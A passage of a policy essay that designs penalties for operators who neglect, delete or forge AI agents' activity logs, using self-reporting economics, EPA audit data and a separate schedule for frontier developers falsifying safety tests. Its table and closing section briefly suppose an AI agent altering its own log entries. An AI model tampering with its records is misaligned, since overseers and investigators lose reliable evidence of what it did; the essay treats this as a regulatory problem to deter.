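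Operators may be tempted to pass off tampering as erasure, so the schedule should protect erasure only if it meets certain conditions. The operator should add a new entry for each erasure, with the details a tombstone would carry and the name of whoever did it. It should erase the cleaner's name and account number but keep the record that a fraud check flagged the payment. It also can't use a privacy request to delete evidence once a dispute has begun, because the EU's data protection law exempts data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure.

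### Discounts for owning up

The schedule should give operators a reason to report forged entries they find in their own logs. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that when offenders are rewarded for reporting themselves, the authorities don't have to find them, and the offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, added that people who report themselves don't spend money on avoiding detection, so the government can sometimes deter the same offences with less enforcement.

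Innes's discounted penalty for self-reporting is slightly less than what the offender would expect to pay by staying silent, including the cost of hiding. Silence about a forged log costs the payment operator $5.04 million on average, so it would report the forgery if reporting cost less. Under the schedule, an operator that reports pays the $4 million it already owes plus $600,000, or only the $4 million if the forger acted alone and against instructions. The forger gets no discount unless he reports himself.

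This won't persuade every operator to confess. An operator that thinks it has only a 10% chance of discovery expects to pay $2.8 million by staying silent. A total penalty for confessing that was low enough to tempt it would be less than an honest operator owes, which would make forging and then confessing a good strategy. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) shows that when offenders differ in their chances of getting caught, only those at high enough risk report themselves under the best scheme.

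A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy suggests a further limit. Since 1995 the agency has offered to waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular self-audits, reports it promptly (within 21 days under the later terms) and corrects it within 60 days. A company that finds the violation some other way can get 75% off the punitive part. The company must still pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rules, and it gets no discount for violations that are repeated or cause serious harm.

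*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under this policy between 1994 and 1999 with more than 20,000 that the agency handled in the usual way. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. The average proposed fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in an ordinary administrative case. In one batch of 600 disclosures, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

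Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. If the agency waives only the punitive part, a company gains by reporting when that part's share of the total fine exceeds the chance of escaping detection, whatever the size of the fine. A company that pollutes a river saves a lot of money and has to give it back, so the waiver covers a smaller share of its fine than it would for a company that forgets a form and saves almost nothing. GTE's punitive part was $2.38 million, or 98% of its total fine.

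The same test supports a large added penalty for falsified logs. The operator has an 82% chance of escaping detection. With an added penalty of $24 million, regulators could waive 86% of the $28 million total. That is more than 82%, so the operator would expect to pay less by reporting. With an added penalty of $16 million, regulators could waive only 80%, and the operator would keep quiet.

Companies may also disclose small violations to distract regulators from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this, and they note that small violations may be cheaper to find. Even so, a regulator for AI logs should expect many reports of wrong clocks and few of deleted fraud warnings. It should give credit only for the specific alteration the operator reports, keep inspecting operators equally often whether or not they report, and not treat the number of reports as a measure of success.

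Another study, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared 551 companies that used the EPA's policy with 551 that the agency had caught. It also found that companies tended to disclose violations of reporting rules, but found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led more companies to use the policy. The theory predicts that they would, since a higher chance of getting caught should make confession more attractive.

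*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) proposed tying fines to a company's own investigative effort. One version lowers the fine to the extent that the company's own checks helped the regulator detect the violation, whether or not the company disclosed it. This would remove much of the fear an operator might have that comparing its log with the bank's records every night will produce the evidence that convicts it. But an undisclosed forgery in a log can mislead an investigator while the operator withholds the proof, so the discount for disclosure should be larger.

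### Six versions of the $4 million payment

In each case in the table, the operator was at fault and owes the $4 million once the fault is discovered. The averages use the detection rates above and leave out wrongful findings.

| Case | Added company penalty | Average total cost | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected log: nobody switched logging on | $600,000 | $4.14 million | None |
| Deletion after notice: a manager wiped the log when the investigator called | $1 million | $4.5 million | Fine and ban for the manager |
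| Open correction: the operator fixed a wrong time and kept the original | None | $4 million | None |
| Silent removal: an employee cut two fraud warnings, and an outside hash exposed it | $2 million | $4.8 million | Fine and ban for the employee and anyone who ordered it |
| Invented log: the operator never kept one and wrote one afterwards | $24 million | $5.04 million | Longer ban; possible prosecution |
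| Agent-made alteration: the operator found it and promptly reported it | None | $4 million | None |

The fine for the invented log is 40 times the fine for the neglected one, but because forgers usually escape punishment, inventing a log costs only about a fifth more on average than neglecting one.

If nobody outside the company had held a hash of the log when the employee cut the fraud warnings, the added penalty would be $24 million, as for the invented log, instead of $2 million. The penalty is higher because, without the hash, most companies that did the same would never be caught. The difference still looks harsh for the same act, and a judge may find it hard to explain to the employee's company.

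In the last case, the operator has to produce a protected copy of the prompts to show that nobody told the agent to alter the log. It also has to remove the agent's permission to change old entries. If the operator leaves that permission in place and the agent alters the log again, the operator should pay the $600,000 for neglect. If the operator finds the alteration and doesn't report it, it faces the penalty for falsification.

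The operator that openly corrected its log also pays $4 million, because honesty about the log doesn't excuse the missing approval, but it pays no additional penalty for the correction.

### Trivial edits, easy charges and small companies

Under this schedule, an employee couldn't ruin a company by correcting the spelling of a supplier's name in a log, because the change hides no liability and wouldn't affect anyone's conclusion. How a regulator counts violations matters as much. If an employee removes two entries and renumbers 9,000 others to hide the gap, the company should pay for one deception. Counting each entry separately would lead to totals like those banks paid for missing messages.

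American courts can also strike down an excessive fine. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawfully his and he was free to take it abroad, so his only offence was failing to report it. The Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it would be grossly disproportionate. An operator whose only offence was forging a log could make a similar argument against a $24 million penalty. Deceiving an investigator is worse than staying silent, but judges should still be able to reduce the penalty if the operator proves that the payment wasn't its fault.

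A more serious worry is that prosecutors will charge people with falsifying records because they can't prove anything else. Sanchirico cites an article by Daniel Richman and William Stuntz that criticizes such "pretextual" prosecutions for making convictions less informative. If prosecutors convict a suspected fraudster of altering a log, the public can't tell whether they stopped a fraud or failed to find one. He also quotes practitioners who observed that falsified records can lead prosecutors to bring a case they wouldn't have brought over the underlying conduct alone.

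Requiring proof of the hidden offence would prevent this, but it would also reward the best forgers, who leave no other evidence of the offence. The schedule therefore requires the regulator to prove that the false entry concerned a particular payment and could have hidden a liability of a particular size, but not that the operator was at fault. The regulator should also publish what the entry concerned and whether it found any underlying wrong. This leaves some room for abuse, and people who distrust prosecutors more than companies may prefer to require proof of the offence.

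Small operators have the strongest complaint about cost. The computing is cheap, but a firm of five people may lack the skills to set up a log properly. The agent's developer or the bank that makes the payments could provide the log and hold the hashes as a standard service. Lawmakers can also base exemptions on what an agent can do. An agent that can't spend more than $1,000 a day doesn't need the same log as one that can send $4 million, whatever the size of the company that runs it.

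Discounts for reporting may help small companies less than large ones. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found that large companies were more likely to use the EPA's policy. A small operator without a compliance department needs a short form and a person to call, and it should get a warning the first time it loses a log through inexperience.

### A different schedule for frontier developers

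A frontier developer's records often concern harm that hasn't happened yet, so there may be no liability to multiply. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover gets a bad result in a safety test. Reporting it would delay a new model and cost $500 million in profit. If the developer falsifies the result, it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, losing the $500 million anyway, and paying a penalty.

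The penalty for falsification has to exceed $2 billion, or 10% of turnover, to make honesty cheaper than falsifying results. At the EU's cap of 3% of turnover, or $600 million, regulators would have to catch more than 45% of falsified results to achieve this. At California's cap of $1 million, falsification would remain cheaper even if the state caught 99% of falsified results.

A penalty of 10% of turnover is possible, but better detection is more promising. If independent testers could repeat the test and expose 80% of falsified results, a penalty of $125 million would be enough, which is well within the EU's cap. The schedule should therefore require frontier developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the work, as New York's original law did. It should also require them to give an independent body hashes of the records on the day of the test.

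A missing record also needs a different presumption when nobody has suffered a loss, because a court then has no fault to presume. The regulator can treat an unrecorded test as one that never took place, just as a pilot can't count unlogged hours. The developer would have to rerun the test before relying on it to release the model. This would discourage neglect without a fine, because the delay would cost the developer far more than keeping the record.

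Personal penalties matter more at a company with billions in revenue, which can treat most fines as a business expense. A named executive should certify each safety report, as truck drivers certify each day's log, and should face a ban for knowingly certifying a false one. Protecting and rewarding employees who report a falsification would raise the chance of discovery more than at a small operator, because many employees will have seen the true result.

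A frontier developer should also get less leniency when its own model alters its records, because it can retrain the model. It should still pay nothing for the first alteration it promptly reports. If it then releases the model without fixing the problem or warning customers, it should pay part of the penalties when customers' agents alter records.
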